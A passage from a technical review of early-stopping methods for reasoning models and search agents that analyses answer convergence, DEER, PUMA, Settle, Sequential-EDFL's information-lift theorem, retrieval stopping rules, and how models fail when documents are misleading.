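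Some placeholders last a long time. On a trigonometry problem, the model answered 0 to the first 27 requests, through token 1,728 of a 3,683-token chain, before reaching the correct answer of −24/25. Asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, it answered "D" for more than two-thirds of the chain, although the question had no options. A rule can easily reject a stray letter, but 0 is harder to reject because it is a plausible value for a cosine.

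Mo and colleagues suggest stopping only when the answers to two wordings match. They didn't test this, but it would probably catch many early placeholders. It would be much less effective against settled errors.

### Requiring more matches

The obvious fix is to wait for a longer run of matching answers. Mo and colleagues tried this on 3,420 chains from two models, changing only the number of matches. The middle column covers chains that finished within their token limit:

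| Matches required | Stops at an answer the chain later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 92% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 60% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matches, 216 of the rule's 2,045 stops were at answers that the chain later abandoned. Stopping prevented a correction in 155 of these cases, kept one wrong answer instead of another in 45, and preserved a correct answer in 16. Stopping therefore added a net 139 errors, or about 7 per 100 stops.

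Some imbalance is inevitable because completed chains are usually correct, so stopping early has more chances to lose a correct answer than to gain one. The count also excludes chains that ran out of tokens. Counting those chains as wrong at the end raises the number of correct answers saved by stopping from 16 to 57, still well below 155. None of these figures is a selective risk, because they leave out wrong answers that the chain kept to the end.

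Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules to see whether another combination of settings would work. They varied the number of recent answers, the share that had to match, how often to ask for an answer, the minimum chain length and which kinds of answer to ignore. They fixed three targets in advance: save at least 10% of tokens while losing no more than 1 point of accuracy, at least 20% while losing no more than 2 points, or at least 30% while losing no more than 3.5 points. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, question set and random seed.

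No rule met any of the targets on the problems set aside for choosing a rule. The average loss was 13 points. The smallest loss was 2.7 points among rules that saved 10% of tokens and 11.8 points among those that saved 30%.

The complete failure depends partly on the averaging, which gave a set of 6 AIME problems the same weight as a set of 100 MATH-500 problems. With every problem weighted equally, the best rule that lost no more than a point saved 9.1% of tokens, just short of the 10% target. On a separate group of problems used for training, 478 rules met the target. The failure therefore doesn't show that agreement rules can never work. But a team that tested its rule on only one set of problems could easily have picked a bad rule and thought it was good.

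### Replaying the chain after a wrong stop

An evaluator can find out whether stopping caused an error by looking at what the chain would have done next:

1. Let every chain run to its end, and save it.
2. Find the first point where the rule would have stopped, and grade the interim answer there.
3. If that answer is wrong, grade the answer at the end of the saved chain.
4. Classify the error as premature if the final answer is correct, or unrecoverable if it is also wrong.

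*Stop When Reasoning Converges* did this for five models and five sets of mathematics and science questions. Its "premature" stops leave out those that only prevented a change to another wrong answer. These are the averages:

| Stopping rule | First stops with a wrong answer | Of these, premature | Of these, unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three matching answers | 64.1% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Confidence above 0.95 | 44.4% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

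Very roughly, a third of first stops based on matching answers produced an error in a chain that would have ended correctly, as did a little under a fifth of those based on confidence. The premature share for matching answers was highest, at 66.0%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which was also the most accurate model when it ran to the end. A better model corrects more of its early mistakes, so stopping it too soon loses more correct answers.

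"Unrecoverable" describes only the saved chain, not what a new continuation or a fresh chain would have done. An evaluator should also replay the chain after correct stops. Otherwise the test will count the corrections that stopping prevented but not the correct answers that the chain would later have changed to wrong ones.

### Other signals for stopping

In Mo and colleagues' tests, DEER did much better than agreement rules. DEER uses the model's confidence in a trial answer, which it checks at breaks in the reasoning instead of at fixed intervals. On the training and selection problems together, DEER saved 28% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while the best agreement rule with the same saving lowered it by 6.0 points. At a saving of 33%, DEER lost 2.0 points and the best agreement rule lost 8.3.

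The advantage comes mainly from using confidence as the signal, rather than from where DEER measures it. When Mo and colleagues checked for agreement at DEER's stopping points, a 10% saving came with a loss of 3.8 points, slightly more than before. When they checked confidence at their own regular intervals, a 10% saving came with a gain of 0.7 points.

DEER is very sensitive to its confidence threshold. On the selection problems, it lost 0.3 points with a threshold of 0.995, 5.9 points with 0.95 and 11.4 points with 0.90. Choosing a threshold requires questions with known answers.

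*Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes PUMA, which checks whether the reasoning itself has become repetitive. A small model compares each reasoning step with the one before it. When a step adds little, PUMA gets an interim answer and its confidence, then does the same at the next repetitive step. It ends the reasoning if the two answers match, the first confidence is above 0.98 and the second isn't much lower. To train the small model, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label whether steps added anything new and GPT-4o-mini write more examples of steps that didn't.

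Across the five models, PUMA used 26% fewer tokens with about the same average accuracy. On one model, removing the requirement for matching answers lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and removing the confidence requirement lowered it by 6.5 points. Agreement seems useful as one check among several, even though it works poorly alone.

As a fallback, PUMA also stops long chains that keep repeating themselves but never pass the full check. Depending on the model, 53% to 68% of these fallback stops returned a wrong answer where the full chain would have been wrong too. The fallback therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but the answers it returns are more likely to be wrong than right.

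Settle trains the model to end its own reasoning. It labels 40,000 points in 1,000 finished chains, marking a point "stop" if its interim answer matches every later one and "continue" if it doesn't. The training makes the model's end-of-reasoning token more likely at "stop" points and less likely at "continue" points. After this training, Qwen3-4B used 40% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. On two other question sets, its accuracy fell by 2.6 and 3.7 points.

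A wrong answer that persists to the end also gets the label "stop". *Settle* justifies this by arguing that more reasoning would use tokens without correcting the answer. That is a sensible way to save tokens, but it trains the model to stop on stable errors as well as on correct answers.

The trained model partly learned which correct answers would last. Among interim answers that were correct at the same chain length, the probability of its end-of-reasoning token predicted which would stay correct with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.50, or chance, for the original model.

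| Method | Signal when running | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer convergence | Successive answers match | None for training; correct answers help choose the number of matches |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | None for training; correct answers help choose the threshold |
| PUMA | Repetitive steps, then matching and confident answers | Whether a step adds anything new |
| Settle | Probability of the end-of-reasoning token | Whether an answer matches all later ones; correct answers only to pick training problems and settings |

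### An audit of ten methods

These studies mostly tested mathematics and science questions on models that the researchers had chosen themselves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, replayed ten stopping methods on the same saved chains from five models, including coding and factual questions. The table shows some of their accuracy results for mathematics and science:

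| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Answer convergence | 57.7% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| PUMA | 56.3% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 73.8% |

DEER lost between 3 and 12 points here, far more than the 0.5 in Mo and colleagues' tests, and it was only slightly more accurate than answer convergence. The methods saved different numbers of tokens, so the rows aren't a fair ranking. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Even so, a small loss on one set of mathematics problems may not carry over to a team's own model and questions.

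On factual questions, stopping early could be less accurate than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B got 52.4% right when it answered immediately and 46.5% with DEER, which also used more tokens. Stopping too early was the main cause of failure for most of the methods.

A model can also keep reasoning after the point where it is supposed to stop. At early stopping points, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained signs of continued reasoning, such as "wait" or "hmm". These interim answers partly reflect reasoning done after the stopping point.

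### How much accuracy stopping can gain

Stopping early can improve accuracy if the model would otherwise talk itself out of a correct answer. To measure this, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point $t$ in a chain. One, $\pi_t$, is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now. The other, $\Phi_t$, is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is

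$$\pi_t-\Phi_t.$$

Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being correct in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second, stopping now raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 in the second. A tool that only predicts whether the final answer will be correct would treat the two chains alike. A run of matching answers doesn't measure the current answer's chance of being correct or the final answer's.

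Zhou and colleagues took 379 points in reasoning chains where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct interim answer, chosen without regard to how the chain ended. They generated four new continuations from each point. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

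So even a rule that knew the correct answer and always picked the best stopping point would have raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1% for this model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It would also have saved 39% of the tokens. The rule based on matching answers saved 42% and 49% of the tokens on the two models, but accuracy fell to 65.5% and 61.3%.

Nguyen and colleagues report much larger possible gains from perfect stopping, such as a rise in accuracy from 54.0% to 73.0% for one model on factual questions. Their hypothetical rule counts a question as correct if the model gets it right at any of twelve chain lengths. Many of the factual questions have only two possible answers, so a model could easily guess right at least once in twelve attempts. The answers to Zhou and colleagues' mathematics problems are much harder to guess. This makes their estimate of about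 two points more believable for mathematics, although it comes from only 110 and 80 chains.

Plots of accuracy against chain length can also make long reasoning look more harmful than it is. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains still running at each length, average accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued through this range improved by 8.5 points, but easy problems finished early and dropped out, which lowered the average by 16.8 points.

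The audit found that between 1% and 21% of the time, depending on the model and questions, later attempts failed after a correct one. Some of these failures come from randomness in sampling the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues drew eight answers at each of several random points, the average drop in accuracy from an earlier point to a later one was only 1.2 percentage points more than chance would explain.

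### When the current answer misleads

A model's current answer can change while its eventual answer stays the same. At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed it had made an error and gave a wrong answer. When asked to answer immediately, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended up correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the inserted sentence, so stopping right after that sentence would have greatly reduced accuracy.

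The interim answer can also change while the reasoning text still favors the same answer. Nguyen and colleagues read 40 chains closely, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In chains that switched often between correct and incorrect interim answers, about 40% of the switches they examined happened this way, so checking the text for a change in the favored answer would have missed them.

A model may also have settled on an answer before writing it, as it had in 8 of the 10 wrong runs on one task in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. That study gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to write several lines before the verdict. At each token, the researchers calculated

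$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}),$$

where each probability covers a fixed set of ways to state that answer. They counted the model as committed once $\delta$ favored its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% to 12%, and never switched sides before the answer appeared. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict.

Like stability in *Settle*, this kind of commitment can be identified only in hindsight, and it doesn't show whether the answer is correct. In the eight wrong runs, the commitment came an average of 19 tokens before the answer. These were short answers to easy questions, so that average probably doesn't apply to long reasoning chains.

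Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, found similar evidence using questions about images. They measured which option Qwen2.5-VL-7B favored at five points in its reasoning. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option was leading by the midpoint and remained ahead at every later check. Requiring more matching answers in the second half of the reasoning would not have exposed these errors.

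The image often still supported the correct option. Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one while keeping the reasoning the same. By the end of the chain, the real image raised the probability of the correct option by 7.4 percentage points and that of the wrong one by only 1.5. Increasing the model's attention to relevant parts of the image when it gave its final answer, without changing the reasoning, raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five question sets.

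## Stopping when enough information has accumulated

Some rules accept an answer when enough evidence for it seems to have accumulated, rather than when the answer has stopped changing. The most formal of these is Sequential-EDFL, which Shihab and colleagues proposed in October 2025 with a theorem about its error rate. It estimates how much the material in the prompt, such as retrieved documents or worked examples, influences each token, and stops generation once enough influence has accumulated.

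### Information lift

The method calculates every token's probability twice. The full model gives it a probability $P$. A deliberately weakened version, which the paper calls a skeleton, gives it a probability $S$. For questions with retrieved documents, the weakened version is the same model without the documents. For mathematics, it is the same model without the worked examples. The *information lift* of token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far, is

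$$X_t=\min\left\{\max\left\{\ln\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,0\right\},\,B\right\},$$

where $B$ is a cap. The unit is the nat, and a lift of 1 nat means that the full model finds the token about 2.7 times as probable as the weakened version does.

In the paper's two-token example, a model calculates a unit price. The full model gives the word "unit" a probability of 0.4 and the weakened version gives it 0.3, so the lift is $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx 0.29$. The next token is the price, 0.67 dollars, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its lift is $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$, for a total of about 1.67 nats. The four probabilities and the total would be the same if the correct price were 0.76 dollars.

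Lift is positive on average for anything the full model writes. Before the two limits apply, the expected lift of a token that the full model samples is

$$\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{S(y)},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Replacing negative values with zero raises the average further, and the cap can't make it negative. A false sentence therefore accumulates lift just as a true one does, as long as the full model and the weakened version differ.

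In one such failure in the paper, the model answered that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis and joint damage. The reference answer is that nothing harmful happens. The rule stopped at token 38, after lifts of 6 to 10 nats, because the full model was confident in the misconception and the weakened version was not. A lift of 6 nats means that the full model gave a token about 400 times the probability that the weakened version did.

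Lifts were about as high when the rule worked. When asked for the population of the metropolitan area where Tesla is headquartered, the model had lifts of 2 to 4 nats while identifying Austin and 8 to 12 nats while extracting the correct figure of 2.3 million. A true answer can also have almost no lift if the model already knows it. For example, if the model gives the answer a probability of 0.97 without the documents and 0.99 with them, the lift is only 0.02 nats.

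### The running evidence and its threshold

Adding up lift would not make a good stopping rule, since the total rises with length. Sequential-EDFL instead compares each token's lift with a running estimate of its average, $\hat\mu_s$, and keeps a score $M_t(\lambda)$ whose logarithm is

$$\ln M_t(\lambda)=\lambda\sum_{s\le t}(X_s-\hat\mu_s)-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_{s\le t}\hat v_s,$$

where $\hat v_s$ is a running estimate of the variance. The score works like a gambler's bankroll. It starts at 1, grows when lift is well above the estimate and shrinks when it isn't. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets, and the method averages the scores for twelve values of $\lambda$ to get a single $M_t$.

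A gambler in a fair or unfavorable game is unlikely ever to become rich. Similarly, if the score $M_t$ can't grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches a threshold $u$ is at most $1/u$, however long the game lasts, which makes the test "anytime-valid". For a single game, a threshold of 10 would be enough to keep this probability within $\delta=0.1$. Sequential-EDFL may restart the score when the text changes topic, so it saves part of the 10% for later segments and starts with a higher threshold of 16.4. By the fifth segment, the threshold is 411. In the Tesla example, the score reached 17.8 at token 43 and generation stopped.

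### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The theorem concerns an event that is quite far from what most people would call sufficiency. Let $\mu_s$ be the true expected lift of token $s$, given the text before it. The theorem bounds at $\delta$ the probability of stopping when

$$\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}(X_s-\mu_s)<\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is the stopping point and $\epsilon$ is any positive number. "Sufficient" here means that lift has exceeded its own expected value by at least $\epsilon$ in total.

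The experiments instead use the label mentioned earlier, which counts a stop as sufficient if the text is complete and its answer matches the model's final answer. The paper treats its theorem as controlling violations of this label too, but no step of the proof connects the theorem to the label. An answer can match the final one whether or not lift has exceeded expectations.

Neither definition mentions the truth. Suppose the model reaches the end of a sentence about knuckle-cracking and the rule stops it there. These are the possible results:

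| Answer at the stop | Model's final answer | Experimental label | Factually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Sufficient | Correct |
| Arthritis | Arthritis | Sufficient | Wrong |
| Arthritis | Harmless | Premature | Wrong |
| Harmless | Arthritis | Premature | Correct |

If the model would later have changed "harmless" to "arthritis", stopping at "harmless" counts as an error even though that answer is correct.

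Shihab and colleagues checked their label by asking GPT-4o whether each partial response was enough to answer the question. GPT-4o agreed with the label 82% to 87% of the time. But they asked it only whether the response was complete, so a complete but false answer could also pass this check. For the three alternative labels they tried, they also judged each stop by the model's own continuation, without a reference answer.

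### Does the theorem describe the results?

Because the theorem allows any $\epsilon$, it limits the probability of stopping at all, which is a much stronger result than a low rate of premature stops. Each token's lift is at most $B$, so the sum above can't exceed $150B$ in a 150-token answer. If $\epsilon$ is larger than that, every stop satisfies the inequality, and the theorem bounds the probability of any stop by 10%. In its discussion of restarts, the paper states directly that the probability of ever crossing any threshold is at most $\delta$.

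The paper classes 86% to 90% of answers in its experiments as high-lift, depending on the data set, and elsewhere refers to these as the stopped answers. Only 1.4% to 2.4% of answers ran out of time. If the score could not grow on average, at least 90% of answers would never have triggered a stop.

In an ordinary test of this kind, the score can't grow on average if some null hypothesis is true, for example that a drug has no effect, so frequent threshold crossings are evidence against that hypothesis. Sequential-EDFL has no such hypothesis to reject, because it subtracts the expected lift, whatever its value, and the score therefore shouldn't grow on average for any text. If crossings are frequent, the estimates of the mean and variance are not accurate or cautious enough for the theorem to apply.

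One possible cause is that the published algorithm starts the estimated mean at zero and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new lift. Suppose every token has a lift of exactly 3 nats, so lift never exceeds its expected value. The estimate is 0.3 after the first token, 0.57 after the second and 0.81 after the third, which leaves apparent surpluses of 2.7, 2.43 and 2.19 nats. With the paper's default allowance for variance and a single $\lambda$ of 0.32, the score passes 16.4 at the fifth token because the estimate is still too low.

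The rate of premature stops is still low, at 8.3% on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but the researchers achieved this by tuning. They inflated the variance estimates with extra factors, whose size they chose using the premature-stop rate on held-out examples. Without these factors, the rate averaged 13.1% over six data sets and exceeded the 10% target on every one. A team that adopted the method would therefore need to measure premature stops on its own questions, as with any other tuned threshold.

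Another result casts doubt on the idea that the score tracks evidence. One of the weakened versions mixes 90% of the full model's distribution with 10% spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, every token that the full model gives a probability of at least 0.1% then has a lift of 0.10 to 0.11 nats, so confident and hesitant answers would accumulate lift at almost the same rate. Yet the paper reports that this version performed nearly as well as the others, with premature stops at 8.9%. Either the software differed from the formula, or the stopping point depends very little on how well the prompt supports a particular answer.

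### How often high-lift answers are wrong

The paper sorts answers by lift and correctness, which is enough to calculate all the error rates. On GSM8K, 72.3% of all answers were high-lift and correct, 15.8% were high-lift and wrong, 8.2% were low-lift and correct, and 3.7% were low-lift and wrong. So 88.1% were high-lift, and the share of those that were wrong is

$$\frac{15.8}{72.3+15.8}=17.9\%.$$

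The same calculation for all six data sets, treating high lift as the acceptance rule, gives:

| Data set | Error rate with no rule | Coverage | Accepted-and-wrong share | Selective risk | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.5% | 88.1% | 15.8% | 17.9% | 90% | 81% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 23.7% | 87.1% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 90% | 77% |
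| ASQA (long answers) | 27.4% | 87.1% | 21.4% | 24.6% | 90% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 22.1% | 88.0% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 90% | 81% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 16.0% | 90.0% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 91% | 83% |
| LegalBench (law) | 28.5% | 86.0% | 22.7% | 26.4% | 89% | 80% |

High lift is barely more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. Accepting only high-lift answers lowers the error rate by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points but still lets through about four-fifths of the errors. As a yes-or-no score, high lift has an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. Low lift is some evidence of error, since 28% to 47% of low-lift answers were wrong, but most were still correct.

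The paper's text gives 13.2% to 22.7% as the share of high-lift answers that are wrong, but these figures are the table's accepted-and-wrong shares, which are percentages of all answers. The correct range is 14.7% to 26.4%. The difference is moderate here because coverage is high, but dividing by all answers always makes the rule look better. The paper also reports elsewhere that 76.8% of the answers stopped on GSM8K were correct, while the four shares imply 82.1%.

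These error rates mostly describe old models. The main tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. A smaller test with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, found premature stops of 7.9% to 9.2%, with 69.5% to 78.3% of answers correct. A current model would get far more of these questions right, but it would take a new test to show whether lift separates its remaining errors better or worse.

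In a companion paper, Akter and colleagues use information lift in certificates aimed at selective risk rather than premature stops.

### What the correctness gate adds

The researchers recommend running the method with a *gate*, which delays a stop until the text ends a sentence and passes a simple check. The check is a calculator for mathematics and, for questions with documents, a measure of how much of the answer overlaps with the retrieved text. A calculator is well suited to the most common problem, confident arithmetic mistakes, which made up 35% of high-lift errors. Waiting for the end of a sentence also makes sense, because in a sample of 200 stops on GSM8K, 42% of the answers cut off mid-sentence were wrong, compared with 8% of those that ended after a number, although only about 14 stops came mid-sentence.

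Averaged over GSM8K, HotpotQA and ASQA, the gate had these effects:

| | High-lift and wrong | Stopped answers that are correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.5% | 76.8% | 90.7 |
| End of sentence only | 14.7% | 79.6% | 93.2 |
| End of sentence and check | 10.9% | 83.4% | 97.8 |

The 18.5% is the average of the three accepted-and-wrong shares, so the drop to 10.9% is in the share of all answers that are accepted and wrong. If 83.4% of stopped answers are correct, 16.6% of them are wrong, although the paper gives that share as 10.9%. By that measure, the gate cut selective risk from 23.2% to 16.6%, a little over a quarter, rather than by the 41% the paper reports.

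The paper also says the gate validates 83% of stops, so only the other 17% need full verification. The only similar figure in the results it cites for this is the 83.4% correctness rate. A live system can't tell which answers are correct, so skipping verification for 83% of stops could let many of the wrong answers through.

Since the gate can only delay a stop, it can't make the score cross its threshold more often, so any valid bound on crossings would still hold. The theorem doesn't guarantee how much the gate improves correctness, which depends on the check and the questions. A knowledge-base lookup might have caught the arthritis answer, but the paper doesn't report how the gate affected correctness on TruthfulQA.

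Stopping as soon as the check passes, without using lift at all, gave much more accurate answers:

| Stopping rule | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: tokens | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged at two sentence ends | 73.4% | 97 | 69.8% | 108 |
| Sequential-EDFL, no gate | 76.8% | 84 | 68.9% | 92 |
| First answer to pass the check | 89.2% | 118 | 85.6% | 133 |

The check uses roughly 40% more tokens and more computing time per token, but it removes about half the errors that Sequential-EDFL returns. Stopping based on lift saves tokens, while most of the gain in accuracy comes from comparing the answer with something outside the model.

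### Deciding when to stop searching

A system that searches for documents also has to decide after each search whether to stop. Retrieving more documents takes time and money, and can distract the model. A natural rule is to stop when new documents add little to the ones already found.

Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, tested this idea directly. Their system ranks paragraphs once, gives the model one more paragraph in each round, and asks for an answer every time, up to five rounds. One candidate signal measured how many words a new paragraph shared with the earlier ones, giving more weight to rare words. A high overlap means that the paragraph is mostly redundant. The researchers combined this and other signals into 381 possible rules, and the best one didn't use overlap at all. It stops in round $r$ if

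$$a_r=a_{r-1}\quad\text{and}\quad m_r>0.25,$$

where $a_r$ is the answer and $m_r$ is the estimated probability that it is correct. The estimate comes from the gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at the start of the answer. For each model, the researchers used 100 questions with known answers to convert this gap into a probability.

In one example, the model had to name a 1979 Shakespeare film featuring the poet who wrote "Whale Nation". Given a paragraph about the poet, it answered "Titus Andronicus" with an estimated probability of 0.30. A rule based only on the probability would have stopped there. After a second paragraph, about the film, the model changed its answer to "The Tempest". It repeated that answer in the third round, and the rule actually used stopped with the correct title.

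On two sets of multi-step questions and three models, TASR got an average F1 (a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer) of 57.4, using 3.1 model calls per question. Always using three paragraphs scored 54.0, and always using five scored 60.5. The rule is therefore a good way to save calls, and it also worked on other document collections and on a model with 550 billion parameters.

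It is much less informative about whether an accepted answer is true. The second condition lets the system stop at answers with an estimated 75% chance of being wrong. Kieback and colleagues report that without this condition, about 3% of runs stopped because the model repeated a wrong answer before the key paragraph arrived, and that the condition fixed about half of these. The 3% excludes wrong answers that the model repeated after the key paragraph arrived, which are probably far more common because the average F1 was only 57.4.

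Signals based on the documents alone did badly. A model that scores how relevant a paragraph is to the question triggered a stop in the first round almost every time, and adding it to the stopping rule lowered F1 by 4 to 14 points. It scored whether a paragraph was on topic, but an on-topic paragraph may not support the language model's current answer.

In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) trained a small model to judge whether the documents found so far were enough and to list what was missing. Letting this judge end searches by Search-R1, an existing search agent, cut the number of searches over 800 test questions by 3.7% and lowered accuracy from 44.9% to 44.3%. The drop in accuracy was small, but the judge stopped early on only 69 questions. In 27 of those cases (39%), a fixed answering prompt could not yet produce the reference answer from the documents.

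Both results can be true because they have different denominators. Of the 800 questions, only six went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Many of the other unsafe stops were on questions the agent would have got wrong anyway. The 39% is the relevant figure for anyone relying on the judge's verdict that the documents suffice. Luo had chosen a threshold at which 91% of the judge's "stop" verdicts were right on validation questions, but there were only 11 such verdicts. On the test questions, the share fell to 62%.

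Search agents often make the opposite mistake and search for too long. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds that useful evidence tends to arrive early and that agents then keep running searches that yield little. Accuracy depended more on how much of the relevant evidence agents found than on how many searches they ran. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that agents can correctly judge a run of results useless and still keep searching. Telling them how many useless results they had seen didn't make them stop on that basis, but software that enforced their judgment made them stop.

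Training can teach an agent to stop searching sooner. The agent in *KARL* (2026) learned to commit to an answer once further queries added little. On a question with five conditions, it answered after confirming all but one, while another model searched for all five and used up its 200 steps without answering. Stopping at that point may well be the better policy on average, but searches can stop helping whether or not the last condition holds.

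### Documents that suffice for a false answer

Researchers usually define sufficiency so that a system can judge whether documents are sufficient without knowing the right answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call documents sufficient if they contain enough information to support some plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition deliberately counts documents as sufficient even if the answer they support is wrong.

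Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition quite well, agreeing with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Jain and Garimella, in *Knowing What's Missing*, report that simple prompts often fail when a question requires inference, and propose having the model first suggest what information might be missing. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, use small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect when it has read enough of a long document. These methods are meant to detect whether the necessary information is present, not whether it is accurate.

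Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and found that they still answered some questions wrong when the documents were sufficient, for instance because they failed to combine two facts. When the documents were insufficient, the models were correct 35% to 62% of the time because of prior knowledge, lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and partial clues. A rule that rejected every answer with insufficient documents would therefore discard many correct ones. The researchers did better by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, which increased the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. This required training on answers already marked right or wrong.

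Information lift has the same weakness when the weakened version is the model without its documents. Suppose a retrieved page names the wrong singer for a song. The model might give that name a probability of 0.8 with the page and 0.01 without it, for a lift of 4.4 nats. The gate's check for overlap with the documents would also pass the answer, because the name is on the page.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, ran an experiment very close to this one. Setiawan took passages that contained the correct answer and replaced it with a plausible wrong one, such as the actress Anne Archer in place of the singer Tami Lynn. Three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each received one altered passage and four that didn't contain the answer, with instructions to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

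When all five passages lacked the answer, the models tried to answer at most 1% of the time. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Telling the models to first reason about whether the information was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. The models were following their instructions reasonably well, because the passages did contain enough information to answer, even though it was false.

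Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the one the model gave without any passages, and abstaining if the two conflicted. This cut the answer rate on altered passages to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate on accurate passages from 79.3% to 33.4%, since small models often lack the knowledge to confirm a correct answer. A related check tested whether the passages contradicted the model's own answer, but it couldn't detect an altered passage when the model's own answer was already the planted one.

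Larger models with a search tool have a similar problem. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 invented research tasks, such as finding which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single record stated the answer, but the agent could work it out by combining several. The researchers then added one false document, for example a trade review that named another supplier, and left everything else in place. Three-run averages were:

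| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, with 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It found at least one accurate record in all 100 tasks, but the share in which it found a complete set fell from 45% to 16%. A direct statement of the answer seems to have made further searching look unnecessary. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised accuracy only from 12% to 28% in a single run. An instruction that specifically warned about summaries raised it to 67%, but the researchers knew what the trap was when they wrote that instruction.

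Stopping too soon was a large part of the problem, but not all of it. When GPT-5.4 received every record at once instead of having to search, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false document. But in one of the search runs that the researchers read closely, the agent had already retrieved enough records to identify the right supplier and still returned the name from the false review.

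## Bounding the error rate with labels and outside evidence

With enough labeled questions, a team can choose an acceptance threshold that keeps selective risk below a target. An observed error rate below the target doesn't guarantee that the true risk is below it, because the observed rate may be low by chance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, tunes its thresholds on held-out questions but claims no formal guarantee for the resulting risk.

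Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 500 labeled answers, and 20 of them are wrong. The observed selective risk is 4%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate $u$ at which 20 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{500}{k}u^k(1-u)^{500-k}=0.05,\qquad u\approx 0.058.$$

The team can therefore claim a selective risk below 6%, but not below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 500 would contain 20 or fewer errors about 18% of the time. Supporting a 5% target would require at most 16 errors in the sample, or 3.2%.

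### Trying many thresholds

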